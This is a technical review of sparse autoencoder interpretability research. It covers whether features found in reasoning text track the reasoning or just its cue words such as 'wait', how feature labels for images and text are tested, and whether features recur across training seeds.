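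Researchers could measure the directions inside a language model by adapting Lee and colleagues' test to compare the features of image patches inside annotated bowls with those of the word "bowl" at each layer. Text-derived directions failed to steer LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens, which suggests that the distances between image and text features would be large in the layers where the model still uses those tokens. In Gemma, the image tokens don't fit the text features until layer 18. That may be too late to affect what the model writes if Gemma extracts most of the image information it uses in earlier layers, as LLaVA-NeXT seems to. Researchers could test this by erasing the image tokens layer by layer in Venhoff and colleagues' model and checking whether its descriptions stay accurate.

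## Do features found in reasoning text track the reasoning or its wording?

A feature in reasoning text may track the words rather than what the model is doing when it writes them. This makes it harder to trace reasoning back to an image, as does a feature's failure to match across images and text. A model usually writes "wait" when it changes course, so a feature for changing course is hard to distinguish from one for the word. Most of the evidence comes from text-only language models, in which researchers have looked for features of doubt, planning and backtracking.

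### Ten words and a score

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, argue that such features exist and affect how well a model reasons. They compared DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning with reference solutions to the same problems, listed the words that R1 uses much more often, and removed those that are common in books. From the remaining words, they chose ten that signal hesitation or second thoughts, such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively".

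Next they trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller model that learned from R1's output. They ranked its features with a measure called ReasonScore:

ReasonScoreᵢ = nearᵢ · Hᵢ^α − elsewhereᵢ

Hᵢ = −(1/log 10) Σᵣ pᵢ(r) log pᵢ(r)

Here nearᵢ is feature i's share of the average activation of all features on tokens close to one of the ten words, from two tokens before the word to three after it, and elsewhereᵢ is its share on all other tokens. The entropy Hᵢ measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words. It is calculated from pᵢ(r), the feature's average activation near word r divided by the sum of its averages for all ten words. Galichin and colleagues set α to 0.7.

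Suppose a feature supplies 0.4% of the activation near the ten words and 0.1% elsewhere. If it is equally active near all ten, H is 1 and the score is 0.003. If it is equally active near two of them and inactive near the others, H is 0.30 and the score falls to about 0.0007. The entropy term therefore penalizes a feature that detects a single word, but it would not penalize one that detects a generally hesitant style.

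Galichin and colleagues examined the 200 features with the highest scores and judged that 46 showed clear patterns of uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then steered the model with each of the 46 by adding the feature's direction at twice its maximum activation as the model wrote. On MATH-500, a set of math problems, nine of the features raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 made little difference and eight lowered it by up to four points. The researchers tested the best nine, and one feature that shortened the reasoning, on two more benchmarks, the AIME 2024 math competition and the science questions of GPQA Diamond. The table shows three of these ten features, with accuracy in percent (by majority vote over four answers) and average reasoning length in thousands of tokens.

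| Feature | AIME: accuracy | Length | MATH-500: accuracy | Length | GPQA: accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.3 | 12.4 | 93.2 | 3.9 | 50.0 | 7.9 |
| 61104 | 66.7 | 12.0 | 95.0 | 3.6 | 53.0 | 7.5 |
| 16778 | 56.7 | 14.1 | 94.0 | 4.7 | 51.0 | 9.0 |
| 3942 | 56.7 | 11.1 | 93.0 | 3.4 | 46.5 | 6.7 |

The largest gain, from the best of ten features, was only four more correct answers on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Still, feature 61104 improved accuracy on all three benchmarks while making the reasoning slightly shorter, so extra length can't explain its effect.

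Galichin and colleagues also tested when the features arise. They trained a dictionary on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and then trained it further on R1's reasoning text, on the reasoning model's hidden states, or on both. They counted a feature as present if the new dictionary contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The base model's dictionary had none of the 46 features, and only 4% appeared when the base model read R1's reasoning. When the reasoning model read that text, 51% or 60% appeared, depending on the order of training. Both models read the same text, so the difference evidently comes from fine-tuning. But fine-tuning also taught the model when to write "wait", so a feature for writing that word would appear at the same stage as a feature for having doubts.

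### One model with and without its reasoning

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, avoided choosing words in advance. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B the same math problems in two modes. It reasoned as usual in one, and in the other they made it leave its reasoning block empty and write the solution directly. They trained a separate TopK autoencoder for each mode on hidden states from layer 13, with 20 active features per token.

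In thinking mode, feature 4416 accounted for 82 of the 100 strongest activations on easy problems and all 100 on the hardest. It was active during trial and error, for example when the model wrote that an approach wasn't working. Without thinking, the strongest feature responded mainly to LaTeX, the code for typesetting formulas. On easy problems, words that mark reasoning, such as "therefore", made up 6.1% of the tokens that activated the leading features in thinking mode, compared with 2.9% without thinking. On medium problems, the shares were nearly equal (5.5% and 5.3%).

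The two dictionaries differ in their training text, batch size and number of passes through the data, so some of the contrast may have nothing to do with how the model reasons. An intervention within thinking mode avoids this difficulty. Cheng and colleagues suppressed each of the three most active features while the model wrote its reasoning:

| Effect of suppression | Feature 28634 | Feature 4416 | Feature 8893 |
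|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases such as "wait" and "let me", per 1,000 tokens | +34.2 | −19.4 | −4.3 |
| LaTeX expressions, per 1,000 tokens | −40.3 | −35.2 | −29.5 |
| Final answers still in the required box | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Length of output | +454% | +410% | +107% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning and formatting depend on the same features, and that the model compensates for the loss of feature 28634 by writing more reflective phrases. The figures also fit a model stuck in a loop. The researchers describe the longer output as repetitive, and a loop containing "wait" would produce many reflective phrases without any reflection. These features are also among the most active in the dictionary, so removing one changes the hidden state a great deal. The paper doesn't report removing an equally active feature unrelated to reasoning, which would show how much of the damage is specific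 to these features.

### What a genuine reasoning feature would have to do

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tried to separate the reasoning from the words. They count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

- **Reasoning specificity.** It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
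- **Non-spurious correlation.** It stays inactive on text that has the typical phrases, such as "therefore", but no reasoning.
- **Semantic invariance.** It stays active when someone rewords the reasoning and keeps the logic.

Many earlier studies checked little more than the first. They used contrastive selection, which compares a feature's activations on two collections of text and keeps the features that differ most. Ma and colleagues began in the same way. They cut texts into passages of 64 tokens, took each feature's highest activation in each passage, and calculated Cohen's d:

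d = (mean on reasoning passages − mean on other passages) / pooled standard deviation

A d of 1 means that the average reasoning passage activates the feature one standard deviation more than the average ordinary passage. For each configuration (a combination of model, layer, reasoning dataset and ranking method), they kept the 100 features with the highest values. Average d in the main experiments ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, so these features were, on average, more active on reasoning passages than on ordinary ones. But a feature could qualify just by responding to mathematics, because one of the reasoning datasets consists of hard math problems, while the ordinary text comes from the Pile, a broad collection made up largely of web text.

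### Adding the words without the reasoning

To test the second criterion, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases that activated each candidate feature most strongly, then inserted three single tokens, two pairs or one group of three into each 64-token passage of ordinary text. A feature that tracks reasoning should not become active just because a word such as "wait" appears in ordinary text.

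They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens, compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones, and classified each feature by its largest effect size (d). They called a feature "token-driven" if d was at least 0.8, "partially" token-driven if it was between 0.5 and 0.8, and "weakly" token-driven if it was between 0.2 and 0.5. They called the rest "context-dependent".

In the 14 main configurations, 45% to 90% of the candidates fell into one of the three token-driven groups. In another eight configurations, which used other models or ranking methods, the share was 43% to 96%. These ranges include both large and small effects. Strongly token-driven features made up 23% to 66% of candidates in the main configurations but only 1% to 8% in two Gemma 2 models.

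In one configuration, Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, the inserted words raised the candidate features' average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for real reasoning, so a minority of very active features accounts for most of the similarity in averages.

In the main configuration that uses the DeepSeek model and the autoencoder Galichin and colleagues trained, 77% of the candidates were at least weakly token-driven on the math dataset and 59% on the general one. Ma and colleagues chose these candidates by Cohen's d, not ReasonScore, so the result doesn't directly refute the claim about the 46 features, but it is a reason to test them the same way.

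### Counterexamples written by a language model

The context-dependent features might still have tracked reasoning, so Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of them from each configuration and asked another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to find counterexamples. Gemini saw each feature's top tokens and some passages that activated it, then proposed a pattern the feature might be detecting. It wrote text that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased the original reasoning without the pattern. Text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the feature to at least half of its highest activation on the original reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted as a miss if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum.

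None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations, or the 126 tested in the others, met all three criteria. Feature 14872 in Gemma 3 4B is typical. It was active in a model's reasoning about how to share candies or bananas, and Gemini's hypothesis was that it detected first-person planning, in phrases like "I need to" and "I should". The feature responded just as readily to instructions for assembling a bookshelf written in that style, but not to a correct solution of the banana problem, dividing four by two, written in impersonal sentences.

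The paraphrases are better evidence than the false positives, some of which may not be errors. One feature activated on text about someone identifying the bottom board of a bookshelf by looking for pre-drilled holes, which is arguably reasoning. Another activated on a plan for considering the existential dread of a melted snowman, which is harder to count as reasoning.

The test may also be too hard to pass. Gemini could write ten candidates per round for up to ten rounds, and a search that long would probably find exceptions for most features, including good ones. Ma and colleagues don't report running the test on a feature that researchers already trust, such as Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature, so we can't tell how much of the zero result is due to the reasoning features and how much is due to the difficulty of the test.

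### Why sparsity might favor the cue

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem about why sparse autoencoders might settle on words. They model the hidden state on a piece of reasoning as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

The direction v₁ stands for a stable cue such as "wait", and a is its strength. The random vector g stands for everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as phrasing and division into steps. It spreads evenly over n directions at right angles to v₁ and to each other, and its average squared length is 1.

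Suppose the dictionary contains all these directions exactly. The autoencoder could then reconstruct h perfectly, but the L1 penalty discourages it. Minimizing ‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the columns of W are the directions, moves every coordinate toward zero by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it is smaller than that. The cue has all its strength in one coordinate and keeps a − λ/2. The varied part has its strength divided among n coordinates with a typical size of b/√n, and as n grows, fewer of them exceed λ/2. The theorem limits how much of the varied part's squared length survives, on average, as a share of b²:

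share kept ≤ √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√n / (2b)

Here u is the cutoff λ/2 divided by the typical size of a coordinate. When λ/b is 0.5, u is 2 in 64 dimensions and the limit is about 5%, while in 256 dimensions u is 4 and the limit is about 0.007%. An exact formula in the proof gives smaller values, about 1.2% and 0.0006%. If the cue is as strong as the whole varied part (a = b), it keeps three quarters of its length, or 56% of its squared length, with either number of dimensions.

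The limit for TopK autoencoders is weaker. It is (K/n)(2 ln 2n + 2), where K is the number of active features and n is the number of dimensions in which the reasoning varies. With 20 active features and 256 dimensions, the limit is 113%, which rules nothing out. It is useful only when n is much larger than K.

The larger weakness is that the setup assumes the cue is the only stable part of reasoning and the rest is patternless. The proof does not require v₁ to be a word. If a model had a stable direction for abandoning an approach, whatever words it used, that direction could replace v₁, and the theorem would predict that the autoencoder keeps it. Ma and colleagues present the setup as a simplified motivation for their experiments, and it also leaves out how an autoencoder learns its directions.

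### Mixed features, many features and longer stretches of text

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are strict and that cue words and the reasoning they signal often occur together. A model may well write "wait" when it changes its approach, and a feature that responds partly to the word and partly to the change would fail their test. Reasoning could also be spread over many features, none of which passes alone. Their result is therefore evidence against labeling a single feature "backtracking", but it doesn't settle whether sparse autoencoders capture anything about backtracking.

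Their steering experiment adds little evidence. Strengthening three candidate features separately in Gemma 3 12B lowered its GPQA score from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The first two scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that the steering damaged the model's ability to give an answer at all. Galichin and colleagues had used a different model and had chosen most of their features because those features had already improved a math score.

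Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, suspect that the problem comes from describing one token at a time. They averaged the hidden states of Qwen3.5-9B-Base over stretches of 32 to 512 tokens and trained an autoencoder on the averages, in which a single "wait" has little effect. They then compared one backtracking feature from the resulting dictionary with one from each of two token-level dictionaries, using passages that kept the change of plan but not the usual words. The feature from the averaged dictionary detected 66% of the passages, while the token-level features detected under 5%. This supports Ma and colleagues' view of token-level features, but suggests that the hidden states did contain information about backtracking. However, an average over 32 tokens no longer shows which word a feature belongs to, which makes it harder to trace reasoning to an image.

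Using longer units of text doesn't fully separate form from content. In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026), a classifier used features of whole reasoning steps to predict whether a step was correct, and did at least 10% better than always guessing the more common answer. A classifier might achieve this just from how correct steps usually look. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They trained an autoencoder on 1,000 pieces of reasoning that had earned high rewards in reinforcement learning and 1,000 that had earned low ones. Some features separated the two groups cleanly, but they mostly tracked whether a response was finished. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward responses, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. Length, a properly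 closed reasoning block and a boxed answer were enough to tell the groups apart with an AUC of 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Keeping the words and changing the picture

When images are involved, the same doubt extends to ordinary nouns, because the written word "bowl" can activate a "bowl" feature even if the image contributes nothing. Scoring the feature's label against text examples would not reveal this, since sentences about bowls nearly always contain the word.

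Researchers can separate the effect of the word from that of the picture by holding the text fixed and changing the image. For the kitchen photograph, they would replace the bowl with a plate and run the model on the edited picture with its original reasoning about the bowl. If the two pictures are the same size, every word keeps its position, and any difference in the features on the text must come from the image. If the "bowl" feature has an activation of 1.4 on the word with the original picture and still has 1.4 with the plate, it follows the word, whereas a drop to 0.3 would show that it depends mostly on the picture. The tokens just before the first mention of the bowl are worth checking separately, because the word itself may activate the feature so strongly that it hides any effect of the picture. The reverse test keeps the photograph and rewords the sentence, as Ma and colleagues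 did with text.

No published study seems to have run this test on sparse features in a chain of thought. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* comes closest, but it used questions about images instead of written reasoning. Changing the image while keeping the text fixed lowered the average activation of the selected features in every area the researchers examined, though an average can fall even if many of the features ignore the image. The researchers also ran a version of the reverse test on candidate features for spatial relations. They kept the image and replaced the question with a neutral request, such as one to describe how the items are arranged. About 60% of the candidates stayed active, and the others had apparently depended on the wording of the question.

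Other researchers have built the necessary tools but have not applied them to features. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) ran Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 197 pairs of normal and altered images with the same prompt. It then moved the hidden state of the last prompt token from one run to the other and measured how the model's preference between two answers changed. Passing the two hidden states through a sparse autoencoder would show which features account for the difference.

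*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) describes a narrower swap. It replaces the stored information that later tokens read from the image positions but keeps what was stored for the earlier text. This isolates what the model takes directly from the image at that point, whereas rerunning the whole text also changes the information carried forward from earlier words. A feature test would also need the experiment's two controls: swapping an image for itself, which should change nothing, and recoloring an object irrelevant to the answer.

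In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 800 pairs of similar images with different correct answers. They kept the written reasoning about one image, swapped in the other image, and added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again". Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking got 88.8% right when it was given only the new images, but 34.1% when it continued from reasoning about the old ones. Accuracy recovered to 85.4% when a user asked it to look again in a separate message, so it could tell the images apart. Its attention to the image rose only slightly during the added sentence. A "reflection" feature could be active on that sentence and describe the text correctly while the model hardly attended to the image.

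## How can a feature's label be checked?

A label such as "bowl" is a guess based on a few inputs that activate the feature. Anyone who uses the feature to trace the written word "bowl" back to a picture assumes the label is right for both the text and the image, but it can be right for only one.

### Where labels come from

In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) apply the usual procedure to both images and text. They ran images, with questions and answers about them, through LLaVA-NeXT-8B and recorded the feature activations of an existing sparse autoencoder at layer 24. For each of the first 5,000 features, they averaged its activation over the 576 patches of every image and took the five images with the highest averages. They blacked out the patches that did not activate the feature, then asked a larger model, LLaVA-72B,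 what the visible parts had in common. For text, they chose five samples in the same way and put brackets around the tokens that activated the feature.

The examples that activate a feature most strongly are a poor sample of what it responds to. Suppose a feature responds to steam. If the dataset has many photographs of hot soup, the strongest examples may all show bowls, and "bowl" will look like a sensible label. Weaker activations, on kettles and on breath in cold air, would reveal the mistake. As *CoSy* (2024) points out, the strongest images cover only the extreme end of a feature's range. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) examined a model that had learned a known bias, and found signs of the bias in examples from the middle of the range but not in the strongest ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*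 (2025) warns of "interpretability illusions", where bias in a dataset makes a wrong explanation look convincing. According to research reviewed in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), labels based on the strongest examples are also easy to manipulate.

In images, averaging over patches can hide strong activation in a small area. An activation of 3 on the four patches that show a small bowl averages about 0.02 over the whole picture, a fifth of the average for a faint activation of 0.1 on every patch. The five chosen images may therefore leave out the places where the feature is most active.

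### Predicting activations on new text and images

A good label lets someone predict where the feature will be active. Researchers test this on examples that played no part in writing the label. Let A be the set of test examples that activate the feature and C the set that fits the label. Three fractions compare them:

Fit = |A ∩ C| / |A|

Hit rate = |A ∩ C| / |C|

IoU = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|

Fit is the share of activations that the label describes. The hit rate is the share of label-matching examples that activate the feature. IoU, the measure used for masks, is high only if both are high. When researchers show people a feature's strongest examples and ask whether the label matches, they measure fit for those examples but not the hit rate.

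Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show why one fraction is not enough. They imagine a unit that responds to pets and test it on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" gets a perfect fit, because every activation is on an animal. The label "dog" gets a perfect hit rate, because every dog activates the unit. Only "pet" gets an IoU of 1, compared with 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal". (They call fit "recall" and the hit rate "precision", the reverse of the names used when the feature is treated as a detector of the concept.)

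Two tests check whether a score for labels is reliable. One randomly deletes half of the correct concept labels, which makes the concept too narrow, and the other adds wrong ones, which makes it too broad. A reliable score should drop in both tests. Only five of 18 scores passed both, including IoU and the correlation between label and activation. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) therefore has human raters evaluate labels by correlation across all inputs.

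Language models do most label checking at scale. In simulation, a model reads the label and predicts how active the feature will be on new inputs, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* extends simulation to images. In detection, the model only judges which examples the label fits. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested each label on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that did not. The average score for their 32,768-feature dictionaries was 0.72.

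In an invented example, a feature labeled "bowl" is tested on 10,000 images and 10,000 sentences, and 200 of each are about bowls. It is active on 80% of the bowl images and 1% of the others (the false-alarm rate). In text, it is active on 90% of the bowl sentences and 12% of the others, because it also responds to the word "round".

| Measure | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 90% |
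| False-alarm rate | 1% | 12% |
| Activations that involve a bowl | 160 of 258 (62%) | 180 of 1,356 (13%) |
| IoU | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Correlation | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Accuracy on 100 examples with bowls and 100 without | 89.5% | 89% |
| Accuracy on 100 active and 100 inactive examples | 81% | 57% |

If a label must fit at least half of a feature's activations to pass, "bowl" passes for images but fails for text, where most sentences that activate the feature are not about bowls. But a test with equal numbers of bowl and non-bowl examples gives almost the same accuracy for images and text, because bowls are 25 times as common in the test as they really are.

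Detection catches this failure but can miss a label that is too broad for its feature. Suppose a feature labeled "bowl" is active on only 20 of the 200 bowl images and on nothing else. Every image that activates it fits the label, and fewer than 2% of the inactive images show bowls, so the label scores about 99% on detection. Yet the feature misses 90% of the bowl images, and its IoU with them is 0.10.

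The result also depends on how common bowls are in the test set. If only 20 of the 10,000 images showed bowls, the same hit and false-alarm rates would give a fit of about 14%, and the label would fail for images too. The label "bowl" can therefore work well on kitchen photographs but poorly on pictures from across the web.

A wrong label can also pass the test. If bowls and steam occur together in the held-out photographs, as they did in the originals, "bowl" will accurately predict when a feature that responds to steam is active. Researchers need pictures of empty bowls and steaming kettles to tell which one the feature responds to. Ma and colleagues did something similar with text when they inserted cue words into passages that had no reasoning.

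### Do the images resemble one another?

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a score that needs no label. It measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. A separate vision model, DINOv2, turns each image into a vector, and sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between images n and m. The feature's activations are rescaled so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. With aₙ as the rescaled activation on image n, the monosemanticity score is a weighted average over all pairs of different images:

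MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

(The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead, but this would put the scores of sparse features near zero, and the paper reports scores up to 1.)

Suppose two pictures of bowls have activations of 1 and 0.8 and a similarity of 0.7 to each other. A picture of a dog has an activation of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.05 to each bowl. The score is 0.569/0.98, or 0.58, because the pair of bowls has most of the weight. An unweighted average would be 0.27.

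Pach and colleagues trained autoencoders on CLIP's image encoder with ImageNet photographs. CLIP's best neuron scored 0.01 at every layer they tested. The best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86 in dictionaries with as many features as CLIP had neurons, and 1.00 in dictionaries 64 times as large. In one of the same-size dictionaries, about 90% of the features scored higher than the original neurons.

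The rescaling probably exaggerates this contrast. If a neuron's activations spread evenly above and below zero, a typical image gets a weight of around a half. The neuron's score is then close to the average similarity of all images, whatever the images that activate it most strongly show. For a sparse feature, most images have an activation of exactly zero, so they don't count toward the average. A perfect score can also mean very little, since a feature active on just two nearly identical photographs would get one.

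To see whether people agreed with the score, the researchers showed them the 16 strongest images for each of two features and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. Each of the 1,000 questions received three answers, and the majority agreed with the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement rose from 55.7% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 to 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. Because people saw only the strongest images, the study does not test what the score adds by including weaker ones.

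A high score means that DINOv2 represents the feature's images similarly. It does not show that the label is right, and it covers only images. The feature that Liao and colleagues found for pugs in pictures and "umpire" in text could score very well. A feature for things people ride has a clear meaning but would probably score badly, since horses and jet skis look different.

### Comparing the label with its examples

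Another check uses a model trained to match images with text. Lanza and colleagues took the images behind each label and used two such models, CLIP and ALIGN, to rank all the labels by how well they matched those images. A label passed if it ranked in the top n for its own images, with n from 1 to 5. Under ALIGN, the pass rate averaged over these five cutoffs was 67.0%, compared with 22.0% for an earlier labeling method. The paper's claim of an improvement of up to 45% refers to this difference in percentage points. Under CLIP, the rates were 65.8% and 24.6%.

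The main change was to show the labeling model each image's question and answer. This can help it recognize a fragment of a picture, but it can also introduce a word unrelated to the feature. If the question is "What is in the bowl?" and the feature responds to wood grain on the table, the label may mention a bowl. The matching test might not detect this, because it used the same five images as the labeling, with the inactive patches blurred but not removed.

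The new method also produced fewer labels. It classed 470 features as visual and 132 as multimodal, compared with 1,391 visual features for the earlier method. Its higher pass rate may partly come from leaving difficult features unlabeled, and each label presumably had to outscore fewer others. When Lanza and colleagues compared images with broad categories such as "color" or "object", the two methods scored almost the same (22.0 and 20.8 under CLIP, 16.74 and 16.72 under ALIGN).

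The researchers called a feature multimodal if the text encoders of both CLIP and ALIGN gave its image label and its text label a similarity above 0.8. Of the 249 features with both labels, 132 qualified. With a threshold of 0.7, 223 would have qualified, and with 0.9, only 23. The number of "shared" features therefore depends heavily on a cutoff that nobody has calibrated against human judgments. Agreement between the two labels is also weak evidence that a feature is shared if either label is wrong.

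### Finding the feature in the picture

A bowl feature should be active where the bowl is. Network Dissection, an early method that *CoSy* describes, measures this as the IoU between the area that activates a unit and a hand-drawn mask of the object. In vision-language models, the size of the image patches limits this score. Each image token in Gemma 3 4B covers a patch of 56 × 56 pixels, so a square bowl 100 pixels wide touches four to nine patches, depending on its position. Even if the feature is active on exactly the patches that contain part of the bowl, its IoU will be between 0.35 and 0.80.

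Some autoencoders take one vector for each whole image, so there are no patch activations to display. Olson and colleagues trained theirs on such vectors and drew relevancy maps, which highlight the regions responsible for a feature's activation. For a feature that responded to several kinds of whale, the maps highlighted an orca in one picture and a gray whale in another.

The location where a feature activates narrows down its possible meanings but rarely leaves just one. A feature that activates on a white bowl could represent bowls, white things, round things or ceramics. Testing it on pictures of blue bowls and white plates would help separate these. Location is also unreliable when the encoder mixes information between patches, as in VISTA's CLIP version, where the strongest token usually lay outside the object.

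### Revising the label

Researchers can use failed predictions to improve a label. In the invented example, most of the 1,176 false alarms in text contain the word "round". A researcher who noticed this could change the text label to "round" and test it on new sentences. The revised label might pass easily, but the feature would no longer connect a sentence about a bowl with a picture of one.

A check of a feature's label should look for inputs that activate the feature but don't fit the label, and for inputs that fit the label but don't activate the feature. The inputs that activate the feature most strongly can't include the second kind, but a researcher can find those in labeled datasets or create them with an image generator.

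Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used AI agents to experiment on neurons in a language model and describe them. One test was to write new text using only a description. Some of this text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that a description captures something that activates the neuron, but the test cannot rule out that other things activate it too.

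A label that has been revised repeatedly, such as "bowls, round tables and some hats, except in cartoons", may fit every example seen so far without identifying what they have in common. The final test therefore needs examples that were not used to write or revise the label.

### What would a meaningless feature score?

Labels for partly random features can score almost as well on automated tests as labels for fully trained ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary autoencoders trained on text models with three restricted versions. The first fixed its decoder directions at random values. The second fixed its encoder at random values, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. The third let decoder directions move, but only while their cosine similarity to a random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. The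 restricted versions reached 0.87 on automated tests of labels, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones.

Of the three baselines, the fixed encoder is the most relevant control for labels, because training cannot change the direction each feature responds to. If its features are easy to label, this may be because hidden states are already organized by topic, so that the inputs furthest along even an arbitrary direction are related. In the baseline with random decoder directions, the encoder still learns when each feature should be active, and the label describes those activations. The third baseline also leaves considerable room to learn, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to some meaningful direction.

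Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features, of which about 20 were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, every type of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance. Three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

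Another baseline is a model with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoders trained on random language models often got label scores similar to those for trained models. In *SAEBench* (2025), autoencoders for a trained model scored only slightly higher on labels than those for a random one, but much higher on sparse probing, which tests how well individual features pick out known concepts. One likely reason is that a random model still gives each word its own vector, so a feature for the word "bowl" is easy to find and label even though the model has learned nothing about bowls. Similarly, an untrained vision encoder would still preserve differences in color and brightness, so a "white" feature would be weaker evidence of learning than a feature for things people ride.

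As a third comparison, the researcher can shuffle the labels, so that each feature gets another feature's label, and repeat the test. This shows how much of a score comes from labels that fit almost anything. The control is especially important for VISTA's matching rate, which accepts any one of three labels, because a label such as "everyday object" suits most photographs. Lanza and colleagues' ranking has a similar control built in, since each label must outrank the others.

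Some measures separate learned features from random ones. Olson and colleagues looked for features that cover a whole category in ImageNet's hierarchy, such as woodwind instruments. They scored each feature by dividing the number of classes that activated it by the number of classes in the smallest category containing all of those classes. Across 40 layers of DINOv2, 479 of 491,520 autoencoder features scored above 0.99, compared with six of 491,520 random vectors. This is strong evidence that the autoencoders learned real categories, but only for about one feature in a thousand.

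### Would another dictionary have the same feature?

An autoencoder starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. If a "bowl" feature appears with one seed but not another, it is hard to call it a unit of the model, however well its label scores. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their seeds, then matched their features one to one so that the paired directions were as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same match by encoder direction as by decoder direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

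Dictionaries of 131,072 features trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds shared only 30% of their features. Smaller dictionaries trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. Even across nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a Pythia dictionary appeared in none of the others. Longer training increased the overlap, larger dictionaries reduced it, and the older L1 autoencoders were more consistent than TopK ones. Shared features had better label scores on average, but some unshared ones also scored highly. One that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases had a detection score of 0.865, but its closest match in the other dictionary was unrelated. A good label score therefore does not show that another training run would find the feature.

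Similar directions do not guarantee similar behavior either. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on image encoders. Li removed a feature's contribution, separately removed that of its partner from another seed, and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output, δ and δ′:

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25. The pass rate was 12% at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a dictionary half the size. No pair passed when Li replaced the second dictionary with one of random directions or shuffled the partners.

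Most outcomes could be predicted from what the two features add at the layer where the autoencoder works. There the error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine similarity of their directions, ρ is the similarity of their patterns of activation across image tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With equal strengths, a direction similarity of 0.95 and an activation similarity of 0.7, the error is 0.67, well above the limit. If the activation similarity is also 0.95, it falls to 0.20. Comparing directions alone can thus pair a feature for whole bowls with one for rims. Li also wanted to know whether passing features kept their names from one seed to another, but the available object annotations named too few features to tell. The autoencoders were small and trained on only 4,000 images, so larger ones might be more or less consistent.

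Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They assume that a model builds its vectors from a fixed set of "atomic" features and prove that a good enough dictionary will recover the most common ones, given suitable sparsity and data. For a dictionary of m features, the theorem guarantees recovery of atomic feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs on which the feature is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all features beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. A larger dictionary makes T(m) smaller, so the guarantee covers rarer features. The guarantee is weak. If the share of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i², the number of guaranteed features grows only with the square root of m, so a dictionary 32 times as large guarantees fewer than six times as many features.

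The experimental results were much better than the guarantee. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, a standard method without sparsity, the overlap was at most 15%.

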